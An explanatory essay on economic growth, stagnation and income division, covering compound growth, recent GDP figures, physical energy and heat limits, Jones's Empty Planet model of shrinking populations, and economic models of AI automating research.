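# Growth, stagnation and the division of income in a world that no longer grows

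## What do growth, stagnation and a steady state mean?

Economic growth is a sustained rise in an economy's real output. Economists usually measure output by gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of the goods and services that a country produces in a year. To get real output, statisticians remove the effect of rising prices. For the third quarter of 2026, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), gives growth at an annual rate of 6.2% in current dollars and 4.3% in real terms, so nearly a third of the growth in current dollars was inflation.

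Total output and output per person can grow at different rates. Total output can rise simply because there are more people. If total output stays constant while the population shrinks by 0.5% a year, output per person rises by about 0.5% a year. Living standards depend on output per person, while the strain an economy puts on the environment depends more on total output.

GDP measures production, which is only loosely related to how well people live. *Growth, degrowth, and green growth* (Gilbert, 2026) gives the example of someone who pays for a gym and never goes, drives to a desk job and ends up on heart medication. That person adds more to GDP than a colleague who cycles to work and rarely needs a doctor. GDP also leaves out the environmental damage that production causes. Still, higher output has tended to come with more jobs, higher wages and more tax revenue, which is why governments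 watch GDP closely.

### Compound growth

Growth compounds, because each year's increase comes on top of a base that already contains all the earlier increases. If output starts at Y and grows at a rate g, then after t years it is Y × (1 + g)^t. There is a shortcut for the time it takes to double: divide 70 by the growth rate in percent. (The 70 is a rounding of 69.3, which is 100 times the natural logarithm of 2.)

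At 2% a year, output per person doubles every 35 years, so a country that produces $40,000 per person today would produce $160,000 in 70 years, within one lifetime. At 1%, it would produce only $80,000 by then. Economists argue hard over fractions of a percentage point because these differences compound. Over a century, growth of 2% multiplies output per person by about 7.2, growth of 1% by 2.7, and growth of 0.2% by only 1.2.

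### Four situations without growth

A recession is a fall in output that lasts several months, or at worst a few years, before output recovers. A common rule of thumb is two quarters in a row of falling output.

Stagnation means that output per person stays roughly flat for decades without anyone having chosen it. France's total output fell by 0.2% in the first quarter of 2026, did not change in the second and fell by 0.2% again in the third, according to Eurostat's *GDP up by 0.4% and employment stable in the euro area* (2026). That left it 0.2% below its level a year earlier. France would need about twenty more years like this before its economy could be called stagnant.

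In a steady-state economy, a society deliberately holds resource use and population at a stable level. John Stuart Mill defended the idea in the nineteenth century, and the economist Herman Daly developed it in the twentieth. The physical scale of the economy stays fixed, but output measured in money could in principle still rise slowly if people learned to make better things from the same materials.

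Degrowth is a planned reduction of resource use in rich countries. Its supporters expect it to lower output, and they combine it with redistribution. Gilbert lists SUVs, industrially farmed beef and fast fashion among the things they would cut. Degrowth is a process, so it has to stop at some point. A society could shrink its resource use for some decades and then settle into a steady-state economy.

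Whether a society chose to stop growing makes a practical difference. One that plans for flat output can revise its pension promises and public budgets in advance, while one that slides into stagnation still has the promises it made when it expected growth.

The term "steady state" can also mislead, because growth economists use it for a state that can include growth. Take an economy with a yearly output of 100 and capital (buildings, machines, software) worth 300. Its capital-output ratio, the value of the capital stock divided by a year's output, is 3. If 5% of the capital, or 15, wears out each year and people invest 24, capital rises by 9, or 3%. If total output also grows by 3%, because there are more workers and better technology, next year's output is 103 and capital is 309, so the ratio is still 3.

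Modellers call this a steady state because the proportions no longer change, even though total output doubles about every 23 years. A less confusing name is long-run equilibrium, the path on which a growth model settles. Whether that path is flat or rising depends on what happens to the workforce and the technology, which the example assumed.

### The record

For most of history, total output grew but output per person hardly did. DeLong, in *The Reality of Economic Growth*, estimates world output per person at about $130 a year in 5000 BC and $250 in 1800. It not quite doubled in nearly seven thousand years, while population rose 180-fold. Figures this old are reconstructed from thin evidence, and their second digit is unreliable. But no plausible error could hide growth at modern rates. At 2% a year, output per person would rise from $130 to $250 in about 33 years.

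On DeLong's figures, world output per person grew by perhaps 0.15% a year between 1500 and 1800, by roughly 1% a year in the nineteenth century and by about 2% a year in the twentieth.

Economists often use the United States to represent the richest countries, since it has been at or near the front for more than a century. The economist Charles Jones reports in *The Facts of Economic Growth* that US output per person rose by around 2% a year for nearly 150 years, from about $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014. That is a nearly 17-fold increase, or a little over four doublings, as the rule of 70 predicts. The average depends somewhat on the starting year. The blog Nintil, using historical data compiled by the economist Angus Maddison, calculates 1.95% a year since 1870 but 1.76% since 1800.

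Projecting 2% growth forward has worked very well as a forecast, but Jones argues that growth theory gives reasons to think future growth could be slower or faster. One reason it could be slower is that some sources of past growth were temporary. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, a 2023 paper, cites his finding that about half of US growth per person since the 1950s came from such sources: more education per worker, less misallocation of resources and a larger share of the population in work. The share in work, for example, cannot rise above 100%, and the gains from raising it run out long before that point.

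*Real GDP per capita* (2021) argues that since 1960 output per person in developed countries has risen by a roughly constant amount each year, rather than by a constant percentage. The same increase is a smaller percentage of a larger output, so an economy that adds $600 per person every year grows by 3% when output per person is $20,000 and by 1% when it is $60,000. Growth of this kind never stops, but its rate falls towards zero and each doubling takes longer than the last.

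Whether output per person grows by a constant percentage or a constant amount each year makes a large difference over time. An economy that starts at $50,000 per person and adds $1,000 in the first year grows by 2%. If that percentage stays constant, output per person reaches about $200,000 after 70 years. If the economy instead keeps adding $1,000 a year, it reaches $120,000. The long American record fits a constant percentage better, but growth has slowed in much of the rich world in recent decades, which fits a constant amount better.

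Britain is a good example of the slowdown and of how easily people exaggerate it, because its economy has grown slowly but has not stagnated. Gilbert writes that the UK economy has barely grown since the financial crisis of 2008. Yet McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles (2026) report in *Q3 2026* that, despite the pandemic, total output in the third quarter of 2026 was 7.9% above its 2019 level and output per hour worked was 8.8% above it. Both therefore grew by a little over 1% a year. This is about half the historical American pace and would double output in some 60 to 65 years.

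### The latest figures

In the third quarter of 2026, total output grew quickly in the United States, moderately in Britain and slowly in the euro area, and fell in Japan. The figures in the table below come from BEA, Eurostat, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) release *GDP first quarterly estimate, UK* (2026) and, for the Japanese government's revised estimate, Xinhua's *Japan's Q3 real GDP shrinks 0.8 pct in downward revision* (2026).

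| Total real output, third quarter of 2026 | Change on the previous quarter | The same change at an annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| United States | +1.1% | +4.3% |
| United Kingdom | +0.7% | about +2.8% |
| Euro area | +0.4% | about +1.6% |
| Japan | −0.2% | −0.8% |

An annual rate is what a quarter's change would amount to if it continued for a full year. American statisticians lead with this rate and European ones mostly do not, so the same quarterly growth looks about four times as large in an American headline as in a British one. Compared with a year earlier, total output grew by 2.3% in the United States, 1.9% in Britain and 1.3% in the euro area. ONS also calculates British growth per person, which was 1.7%.

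The 4.3% figure tells us very little about whether growth is ending or speeding up, partly because it is still being revised. BEA first estimated 3.4% and raised it by 0.9 points within weeks. Japan's figure was revised down, from a fall of 0.1% at an annual rate to a fall of 0.8%. ONS has compared its first estimates since 2000 with the final ones three years later and finds an average difference, up or down, of 0.27 percentage points, which is large compared with the 0.7% quarterly growth in question.

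Quarterly growth would fluctuate even if it were measured perfectly. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, charts US growth at an annual rate of 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025, 4% in the second, 0.2% in the fourth and 4.3% in the latest quarter. Extrapolating from any one of these quarters would have suggested either stagnation or a boom. Ireland's total output, on Eurostat's figures, fell by 7.7% in the first quarter of 2026 and rose by 10.7% in the second. Temporary events cause some of this variation. Xinhua's *Japan's Q3 real GDP shrinks 0.1 pct* (2026), for example, reported that a strong earthquake and long spells of rain kept Japanese shoppers at home that summer.

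Averaging growth over longer periods helps, but only partly. *Secular bipolar growth rate of the real US GDP per capita* (2016) applied wavelet analysis, which separates slow swings from fast ones, to US output per person from 1800 to 2010 and to quarterly figures from 1947 to 2015. Fast and slow spells alternated at every time scale. The paper therefore warns against treating the growth rate just before the 2008 crisis as normal, since growth in a boom is by definition faster than the long-run average. The same warning applies to 2026. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, credits part of this year's growth to a boom in artificial intelligence investment, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026). Nobody yet knows how long that boom will last.

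The OECD estimates that, in the longer run, AI could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points to annual productivity growth if firms use it more widely and intensively. Where productivity grows by 1% a year, a lasting increase at the top of that range would cut the time it takes to double from 70 years to about 44.

### Who gets the output

Everything an economy produces becomes somebody's income. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to people for their work, as wages, salaries and benefits, and the capital share is the part that goes to owners of capital, as profits, rent and interest. The shares add up to the whole, so one can rise only if the other falls.

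They do not show how equally income is divided among households, since a worker may own shares and a landlord may have a job. Economists often measure this with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 1, when one person in a large population has all of it. The coefficient is half the average income gap between all possible pairs of people, divided by the mean income. At a Gini of 0.3, the incomes of two randomly chosen people differ on average by 60% of the mean. If everyone's income doubles, the coefficient does not change.

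When national income grows, one group can receive more without another receiving less. Suppose that national income is 100, with 60 going to workers and 40 to owners of capital. If it grows to 102, the owners can take 42 and the workers still have their 60. The labour share falls from 60% to about 58.8%, and workers may well resent that, but neither group has less than before. If national income stays at 100, the owners can get 42 only if the workers go down to 58. A situation in which both sides can gain is called positive-sum, and one in which any gain to one side is a loss to the other is called zero-sum.

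The division of income between groups is zero-sum if, and only if, total income is fixed. Even then, not all of economic life is zero-sum. Two people who trade can both come away better off, and a worker's pay can rise with age as older, better-paid colleagues retire. The remaining questions are whether growth will end, whether it should, and who gets what if it does.

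## Do physical limits mean that growth must end?

Physical limits make it very hard to believe that growth could continue at today's rates for another ten thousand years, but they rule out almost nothing over the next hundred years.

### More economies than atoms

The best-known version of the calculation is in *This Can't Go On* by Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell. Suppose that world output grows by 2% a year, doubling every 35 years. After 8,200 years it will have doubled about 234 times and will be 3 × 10^70 times its present size. The Milky Way contains fewer than 10^70 atoms. (Karnofsky divides a high estimate of the galaxy's mass by the mass of a hydrogen atom, the lightest kind, and gets about 5 × 10^69.) Nobody could fetch more atoms from elsewhere in that time, because nothing travels faster than light and the galaxy is too large to leave in 8,200 years.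 So each atom would have to support several times today's world output.

In *Limits to growth* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson had already made the argument with faster growth and a longer period. World output was doubling roughly every 15 years, and ten thousand years of growth at that rate would multiply it by 10^200. Each atom in the galaxy would then have to support 10^140 people at today's standard of living, or one person living 10^140 times better.

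These results barely depend on the astronomical estimates, and the growth rate matters far more. If the galaxy held a hundred times as many atoms as Karnofsky thinks, growth of 2% a year would use up the difference in about 230 years. The total growth in Karnofsky's calculation would take some 16,000 years at 1% a year, and more than 80,000 at 0.2%.

### Energy and heat

Limits on energy come much sooner. The physicist Tom Murphy calculates them in *Limits to economic growth*, a 2022 article in *Nature Physics*. World energy use has grown by 2–3% a year for about a century, and growth of 2.3% a year multiplies it by ten every hundred years. Humanity now uses about 18 terawatts (trillion watts). If that grew by 2.3% a year, it would exceed all the sunlight reaching Earth in just over 400 years, the entire output of the Sun in 1,300 years, and the output of every star in the Milky Way 1,100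 years after that. Light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so the last step is impossible with any technology.

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and Earth can only get rid of heat by radiating it into space. A warmer planet radiates more, in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. Murphy sets the heat coming in equal to the heat going out:

T = [(S + W) / 4σ]^(1/4) + 33

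T is the surface temperature in kelvin. S is absorbed sunlight, about 960 watts per square metre of the disc that Earth presents to the Sun, and W is waste heat in the same units, about 0.1 in 2000. σ is a physical constant, 5.67 × 10^-8, and the 33 degrees are a rough allowance for warming by greenhouse gases. If W grows tenfold each century, the formula gives the following.

| Year | Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Warming from waste heat alone |
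|---|---|---|
| 2100 | 0.1% | less than 0.1 °C |
| 2200 | 1% | 0.7 °C |
| 2300 | 10% | 6 °C |
| 2400 | 104% | 50 °C |

Water would boil at the surface around 2430, and life would become unbearable well before that. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2018) projects 12 °C of warming by 2370 if energy use grows by 2% a year. Hein and Rudelle (2020), in *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth*, argue that energy and heat alone cap the size of the world economy, even once it is carbon neutral. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, expect an Earth-like planet to become uninhabitable within roughly a thousand years even if energy use grows by only about 1% a year. All of these papers apply the same simple physics, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

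Solar panels are one way around the heat limit. They add little heat, because the sunlight would have warmed the planet anyway, but at 2.3% growth they would cover all the land in under 350 years. Another way is to move industry into space, which would keep its heat away from Earth, but growth would still face the limits set by the Sun and the galaxy.

A bigger gap in the argument is that output can grow faster than energy use. The geophysicist Dorian Abbot and the economist and lawyer Anup Malani calculate the effect in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (2025). Between 1965 and 2020, world population grew by 1.54% a year, output per person by 1.73% and output per unit of energy by 1.2%. Energy use therefore grew by 1.54 + 1.73 − 1.2, or about 2.07% a year. If population stopped growing and the other two rates stayed the same, energy use would grow by only 0.53% a year and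 would take 1,500–2,000 years to reach the heat limit. If growth in output per person also slowed to 1.2%, energy use would not have to grow at all.

For that to last, people would have to get more value out of each unit of energy for ever.

### Can value grow without matter?

Many economists see no obvious reason why GDP couldn't keep growing despite physical limits. GDP measures market value, which is not a physical quantity. Abbot and Malani give the example of a new pill that greatly reduces pain or dementia in old age, which would add enormously to output but take hardly any extra energy to make. They think Murphy makes a "category error" when he applies physical limits to GDP.

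Murphy replies that the share of spending that goes to physical goods must eventually stop falling, because people cannot live without them. Suppose their supply stops growing when they make up half the economy, while total output continues to grow by 2.3% a year. Physical goods would be 5% of output after a century and 0.5% after two. Food, energy and materials would then be almost free, and one person could buy them all and raise the price. In an earlier piece, Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date*, Murphy supposes that energy settles at 5% of GDP and concludes that the other 95% cannot grow either.

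That conclusion doesn't follow, because energy can become more expensive. Suppose an economy with an output of 100 spends 5 on energy. If output rises tenfold while the energy supply stays the same, and the price of energy relative to other goods also rises tenfold, people spend 50 out of 1,000 on energy, which is still 5%. Murphy's argument also needs the premise that the price of energy eventually stops rising, which means that there is a maximum value people can get from a unit of energy. He asserts that the price settles at a finite level, but everyone's need for energy doesn't imply that it will.

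Whether a fixed energy supply caps output depends on how easily other inputs can replace energy, which economists measure as the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity stays below 1 and people cannot keep making energy more productive, output hits a ceiling. Energy's share of spending, which Abbot and Malani estimate at about 2% today, would then grow. This is the opposite of the vanishing share that Murphy finds absurd. If the elasticity is 1 or above, output can keep rising.

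Murphy's argument about efficiency is stronger. Electric motors already turn 80–90% of their energy into motion, and LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical maximum for white light. But these are limits on motion and light per watt, and we can't infer from them what people could do with the light.

Karnofsky takes on the same objection in a follow-up, *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. He grants that value might grow without matter and asks how good life would have to become. Suppose the best single second of someone's life were worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year. A year of such seconds would be worth about 30 million times the world's annual output. Suppose also that every atom in the galaxy were a person having such a year. At 2% annual growth, the economy would reach that total value in about 9,000 years. (Karnofsky gives 9,150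 because he counts ten times too many seconds in a year, an error that adds only about 116 years at this growth rate.) For growth to continue at that rate for another 1,200 years, each of those people would need a year some 20 billion times better still.

This argument assumes that growth is "really real", meaning that each year brings 2% more of whatever makes output valuable. Growth in official statistics need not meet that condition. Statisticians compare this year's goods with last year's at market prices and link the comparisons into a chain, which could keep rising by 2% a year without anyone ever being 10^70 times better off. Karnofsky sets such "fake" growth aside as a separate debate, and he says he has not proved 2% growth impossible.

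Some people accept the enormous numbers. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2009), answered Hanson by imagining one person with a perfect virtual reality machine, in which whatever he thinks happens, and asked why we shouldn't call his standard of living infinitely higher than ours. One test is what people would give up for such a machine. If an experience were worth 10^71 times a year of world output, by Karnofsky's reckoning a person indifferent to risk would accept almost certain death for a 1 in 10^71 chance of having it. It is hard to believe that anyone would want a virtual reality machine that much.

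*What Is the Upper Limit of Value?* (Sandberg and Manheim, 2021) makes a stricter argument. Even a civilisation expanding at the speed of light gains access to matter only in proportion to the cube of the time elapsed. Its supply of matter therefore grows at a rate of 3/t, which is 0.3% a year after a thousand years and 0.03% after ten thousand, so exponential growth in output would eventually outpace it. This limits output only if the value per unit of matter also has a maximum. Sandberg and Manheim argue that it must, because a finite region can store only finite information and physical brains can tell only finitely many outcomes apart. They estimate that 10^134 bits of storage are within reach over the next 100,000 years, enough to write down a number with about 3 × 10^133 digits. An economy doubling every 35 years would need more than 10^135 years to grow by a factor that large. Their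 argument shows that growth ends, but the information limit is too loose to show that it ends within any period people might care about.

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* (2017), Magnus Vinding considers a related argument that growth could continue because value may depend on how matter is arranged and not on how much of it there is. The number of possible arrangements is enormous, since even a Go board has more legal positions than the visible universe has atoms. Vinding replies that people pay for the song they hear and place no value on the other songs the same memory could have held. Moving and processing information also takes energy, so even an economy of pure software would eventually reach physical limits. The physicist Seth Lloyd, whom Vinding quotes, calculates that computing power could double every two years for only about 250 more years.

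We therefore have strong reason to presume that growth will end within several thousand years, but this depends on a judgement about what beings like us could come to value, which physics alone does not settle.

### Why this century is different

At 2% a year, world output in 2100 would be a little over four times today's. Even if energy use kept growing at its historical rate, which is faster than that, waste heat would warm the planet by less than a tenth of a degree by then. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, accept that physical limits will eventually stop growth but consider them much too distant to do so this century, even if AI greatly speeds growth up. Murphy says his own extrapolation is meant to illustrate an absurdity, not to predict. He does expect energy use to stop growing within decades, but he attributes this to fossil fuels running down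 and population levelling off. An argument that growth must end for those reasons, or because of present-day ecological damage, needs its own evidence.

In a fuller model, however, Abbot and Malani find that the heat limit could arrive in under 100 years, in a few hundred, or never, depending on how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. The limit never arrives when the parameter for this difficulty is 0.9, but it arrives in under 200 years when the parameter is 1.1. The result is so sensitive because the model holds output growth at its historical rate and uses more energy to make up any shortfall. Because energy's share is only 2%, a shortfall of 0.1 percentage points in productivity growth requires about 5 extra percentage points of growth in energy use. People would accept slower growth long before they paid for enough energy to boil the oceans, so in the cases with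 early dates, a shortage of new ideas would slow growth before heat did.

In *Waste-Heat and Economic Growth in the Very Long Run*, Curtis and Lugauer (2025) model an economy that is damaged by waste heat as the heat builds up. Growth slows until it matches the rate at which people reduce the heat released per unit of output. If they don't reduce it, the economy stagnates at a much lower level. Losses are below 2% of output in 2100 and extreme by 2500. These dates are probably too early, because the simulations show 1–2 °C of warming from waste heat by 2100, more than ten times what Murphy's formula gives.

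### Stagnation, explosion or collapse

Karnofsky sees three ways that growth of a few percent a year could end. In stagnation, growth slows until the economy reaches something like its maximum size, and people are left to divide what there is. In an explosion, growth speeds up, perhaps because AI does the work of inventors, until it reaches physical limits. In a collapse, a catastrophe such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic either kills everyone or destroys so much that growth never returns to today's level.

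If rapid technological progress made growth explode, the economy would reach its physical limits sooner, and people would have to learn to live without growth sooner. An economy that doubled every year could keep doing so for at most about 250 years before reaching the limit Karnofsky bases on the number of atoms, and one that doubled every month could do so for about 20 years. Vinding applies this reasoning to Hanson's forecast that a new era of growth could begin within about seventy years, with output doubling every week or two. Vinding concludes that if Hanson is right, growth will fall to nearly zero within a century or two.

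In *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* (2026), the economist Wim Naudé estimates how long industrial civilisation has left. His shortest estimates are based on Murphy's physics. If energy use grows by 2.3% a year, waste heat would boil the oceans in a little over 400 years. (The paper's conclusion gives 400 years for growth of 1.8%, but at that rate it would take about 525.) If a superintelligent AI raised growth in output to 35% a year and energy use grew nine-tenths as fast, the oceans would boil in about 30 years; the paper also gives 26 years, which is an arithmetical error. People would have to expand the energy supply some 12,000-fold in those 30 years and keep building while the planet overheated.

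Naudé's other estimates don't use physics. One comes from the doomsday argument, which treats each person as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. About 117 billion people have been born so far, so on that assumption there is a 50% chance that at most another 117 billion will be. That many births would take about 900 years at today's rate of 134 million a year, or about 3,500 years if birth rates fall and the population settles at 2.9 billion. Critics object that a person is more likely to exist if humanity lasts a long time and has many members, which raises the estimate.

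The last estimate follows the astrophysicist Richard Gott and assumes that we are observing industrial civilisation at a random moment in its life. That moment has a 95% chance of falling in the middle 95% of its lifespan, in which case the time remaining is between 1/39 and 39 times its current age. Naudé dates its start to 1700, 326 years ago, and gets a range of 8 to about 12,700 years. The start date is the only fact this estimate uses. Gott used the 200,000-year age of the human species and got an upper limit of 7.8 million years, so the result depends mostly on which age one chooses.

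## Could growth fade because people and ideas run short?

A shortage of new ideas could be an obstacle to growth this century, though heat and energy are not. Ideas come from people, and in most rich countries women now have too few children to keep the population from eventually shrinking.

### Why growth depends on ideas

Machines alone cannot keep raising output per person. If a country keeps giving each worker more machines, each extra machine adds less than the one before, while the cost of replacing worn-out machines keeps rising. Eventually all investment goes into replacement. Adding workers doesn't help either, since twice as many people with twice as many machines produce twice as much, so output per person stays the same.

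Ideas differ from physical goods because everyone can use the same idea at once. A tractor can plough only one field at a time, but any number of farmers can rotate their crops. Economists call ideas "nonrival" for this reason, and Paul Romer built a theory of growth on this property in 1990. Output per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, not on the number per person. A larger population produces more ideas, and each of them can benefit everyone.

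Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, puts this into two equations. In the simplest version, total output is Y = A × N, where A is the stock of knowledge and N is the number of people, so output per person is just A. The second equation gives the growth rate of knowledge:

growth rate of A = α × N^λ × A^(−β)

- α measures how good people are at finding ideas.
- λ measures how much extra people help. If λ is 1, twice as many people find ideas twice as fast. If it is below 1, they partly duplicate each other's work.
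- β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as knowledge grows.

In the growth models of the early 1990s, β was zero. A constant population then produces constant growth forever, and a larger population produces faster growth. The second prediction fits the American record badly, because the number of researchers rose enormously in the twentieth century while growth stayed near 2%.

If β is above zero, each advance makes the next one harder, and growth stays constant only if the number of people keeps rising. Nicholas Bloom, Jones and colleagues looked for evidence of this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by comparing the growth of particular technologies with the number of researchers working on them. Chip makers, for example, needed more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep doubling the density of their chips at the same pace. Across several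 such cases, β comes out at about 3 if λ is 1, or about 2 if λ is 3/4. With the first pair of values, keeping growth at the same rate takes eight times as many researchers each time productivity doubles.

On these estimates, population growth of 1% a year would sustain growth in output per person of only 0.3–0.4% a year. Much of the 2% must therefore have come from sources that cannot last, such as the rising share of people who do research. With a constant population, growth would fade but not stop. If it started at 1% a year, with β at 3 and λ at 1, it would fall to 0.25% after a century.

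Some newer models avoid this conclusion. In these models, a larger population spreads its research over more products, so each product gets no more research than before, and a constant population can sustain constant growth. *second wave endogenous growth models and automation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds that almost all of these models absurdly imply that an economy could reach infinite output in an arbitrarily short time by quickly cutting the range of products and concentrating research on the few that remain.

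The economist Robert Gordon forecast slow growth on historical grounds. *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) argues that inventions such as electric light, running water and the car changed daily life in ways that can happen only once. Gordon also expected an ageing population and stalled progress in education to slow US growth. He forecast that between 2015 and 2040 output per hour would grow by 1.2% a year and output per person by 0.8%.

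Gordon's forecast for growth in output per hour was close for about ten years, when the average was roughly 1.4%. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson then estimated growth of about 2.7% for 2025 and attributed part of the rise to AI. One year of faster growth can't refute a 25-year forecast, but Gordon's figure now looks somewhat low.

### The Empty Planet

Jones asks what happens to these models if the population shrinks for ever. Suppose that β is zero, that output per person grows by 1% this year and that the population falls by 1% a year. Growth is proportional to the number of people, so it will be 0.99% next year, 0.98% the year after and 0.37% in a century. However long this continues, the total is finite. If g is the initial growth rate and η (eta) is the rate at which the population shrinks, output per person levels off at

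e^(g/η) times its initial level.

With both rates at 1%, income levels off at about 2.7 (e^1) times today's level. In what Jones calls the Empty Planet result, living standards stop rising while the population shrinks towards zero.

If ideas also get harder to find, growth fades faster and the ceiling is lower. It becomes

(1 + βg/λη)^(1/β) times the initial level.

With β at 3 and λ at 1, this is the cube root of 4, or about 1.6. With β at 2 and λ at 3/4, it is about 1.9. The table gives the ceilings for two rates of population decline, and how long income takes to rise halfway from today's level to each ceiling.

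| Initial growth of 1% a year | Population falls by 1% a year | Population falls by 0.5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas get no harder to find (β = 0) | 2.7 times today's income, halfway in 97 years | 7.4 times, halfway in 252 years |
| β = 2, λ = 3/4 | 1.9 times, halfway in 73 years | 2.5 times, halfway in 133 years |
| β = 3, λ = 1 | 1.6 times, halfway in 49 years | 1.9 times, halfway in 86 years |

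(Jones gives halfway times of 85 to 133 years and around 250 years for a decline of 1% a year, but the formulas produce those numbers for a decline of 0.5%.)

The ceiling depends on the ratio of the two rates, so the speed of population decline matters a great deal. The ceiling applies only to output per person. After 250 years of 1% decline, about 8% of today's population would be left, and total output would be between an eighth and a fifth of today's.

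Jones points out that capital loses perhaps 3–5% of its value each year while populations shrink by 1% or less, so most of the buildings and machines left to the survivors would decay before anyone could use them. Some economists have built models in which this inheritance makes the survivors rich, but these models assume that capital never wears out.

The model may even be too optimistic, because it leaves out the loss of knowledge. The economist Michael Kremer noted that Tasmania's technology declined over thousands of years, and that the small population of nearby Flinders Island died out. Kremer doubted that such losses mattered much for the world overall. They might matter more in a world with a tenth of today's population, though writing and computers should make knowledge easier to preserve.

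Jones also lets parents in the model choose how many children to have, and asks what a government seeking the best outcome for everyone should do. In the model, if the government raises fertility early enough, the economy can return to a path on which both population and living standards keep rising. If it waits too long, the population keeps shrinking even under the best policy.

### Will the population really shrink?

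To keep a population constant, women need to have slightly more than two children each on average. Jones used United Nations figures from 2019, which gave 1.8 for the United States, 1.7 for China and 1.3 for Italy and Spain. China's rate has since fallen to about 1.0, according to the UN's *World Population Prospects 2024*, which projected that the country's population would fall from 1.4 billion to 633 million by 2100. The report put the world average at about 2.3, with more than half of all countries below the replacement level.

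A population decline of 1% a year is not an extreme assumption. If women have 1.55 children on average and generations are 30 years apart, each generation is about a quarter smaller than the last, or about 1% smaller per year. American fertility is already close to that level. If fertility settled there worldwide, the world's population would eventually shrink at the rate in Jones's example.

But "eventually" could be a long time. In the UN's central projection, the world's population grows to 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and falls only to 10.2 billion by 2100. This assumes that fertility recovers a little in the countries where it is lowest. If it doesn't, the peak will come earlier.

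The number of researchers could also grow for decades after the population starts to fall. Hundreds of millions of people in India, China and Africa have never had the chance to do research, and better schooling would let the talented among them become researchers. This would delay the Empty Planet, perhaps for a long time, but this source of growth would also run out.

A permanent population decline is harder to establish than a decline this century. Groups that have many children make up a growing share of each generation if their children also have large families. Jones mentions Israel's ultra-Orthodox Jews, whose fertility has been above seven children per woman in recent decades. A small group of this kind could in principle reverse the decline of a whole population, although fertility has fallen in almost every large group that became richer and better educated. The Empty Planet result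 is therefore best read as showing what happens if low fertility lasts for centuries, and nobody can forecast fertility that far ahead.

### Can AI replace the missing researchers?

The N in Jones's equation stands for people, but an idea is equally useful whether a person or a machine finds it. If AI can do research, the supply of researchers no longer depends on births. Better technology could then produce more AI researchers, which would improve technology further.

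This loop speeds up on its own only if a 1% improvement in technology raises the yearly addition to technology by more than 1%, a condition set out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Jones's equation does not meet this condition with a fixed number of researchers. If β is 3, a 1% improvement lowers the yearly addition by 2%, because ideas become so much harder to find. AI can change this if each 1% improvement also increases the effective number of researchers by enough, which means more than 3% when β is 3 and λ is 1.

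Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add two sources of feedback. Progress in one field can make research in another more productive, as better chips do for software, and higher output can pay for more research. In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other fields leads to a "singularity" within six years, meaning that output in the model becomes infinite.

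### Weak links

Jones and a fellow economist, Christopher Tonetti, expect a much slower acceleration because production needs many tasks, and the scarce ones, which they call weak links, limit the value of the rest. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) uses computers as an example. Each of us has about 100 million times as many transistors on our desk as people had in the 1970s, yet we are not 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

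Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model an economy in which either people or machines can do each task, but one task is a poor substitute for another. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1. Suppose that AI becomes infinitely good at tasks that now account for a share s of GDP, and nothing else changes. Output then rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

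Software is about 2% of American GDP. If σ is 0.5, unlimited free software would raise output one time, by about 2%. If σ is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, it would add less than 1%. People would use far more software, but output would still be limited by the supply of things software can't provide.

The same formula gives a gain of about 19% if AI becomes infinitely good at all the work that people could do from a computer, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of GDP. The gain depends heavily on σ. It is 50% when σ is 0.5, and output more than triples when σ is 0.75. The calculation also leaves out the new ideas that unlimited thinking would produce, so it is of little use for judging long-run growth.

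Jones and Tonetti simulate a future in which automation speeds up research. To estimate how fast automation had progressed in the past, they asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge when machines had taken them over. By this measure, machines did 33% of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Machines also improved at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement heroic, with good reason. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the lower bound on that gap falls to 0.1 points.

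In the first simulation, AI continues the historical pattern. Growth in output per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% above the old trend. In the second, all machines improve as fast as computers have. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. In a real economy, physical limits would slow growth before that happened, but in the simulation growth leaves its historical range within a few years.

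Both simulations have variants in which people must always do about 3% of tasks. In these variants, growth speeds up for a while, then falls towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work. They chose that rate by introspection. If machines can do everything, growth explodes in both simulations and the capital share rises to 100%.

These figures come from a March 2026 draft, and later ones are slightly higher. In slides for a talk in May, Jones gave growth rates of 2.3%, 2.6% and 3.0% for the slow scenario, compared with 2.2%, 2.5% and 2.9% in the draft. The fast scenario changed more, with growth now reaching 13% by 2040.

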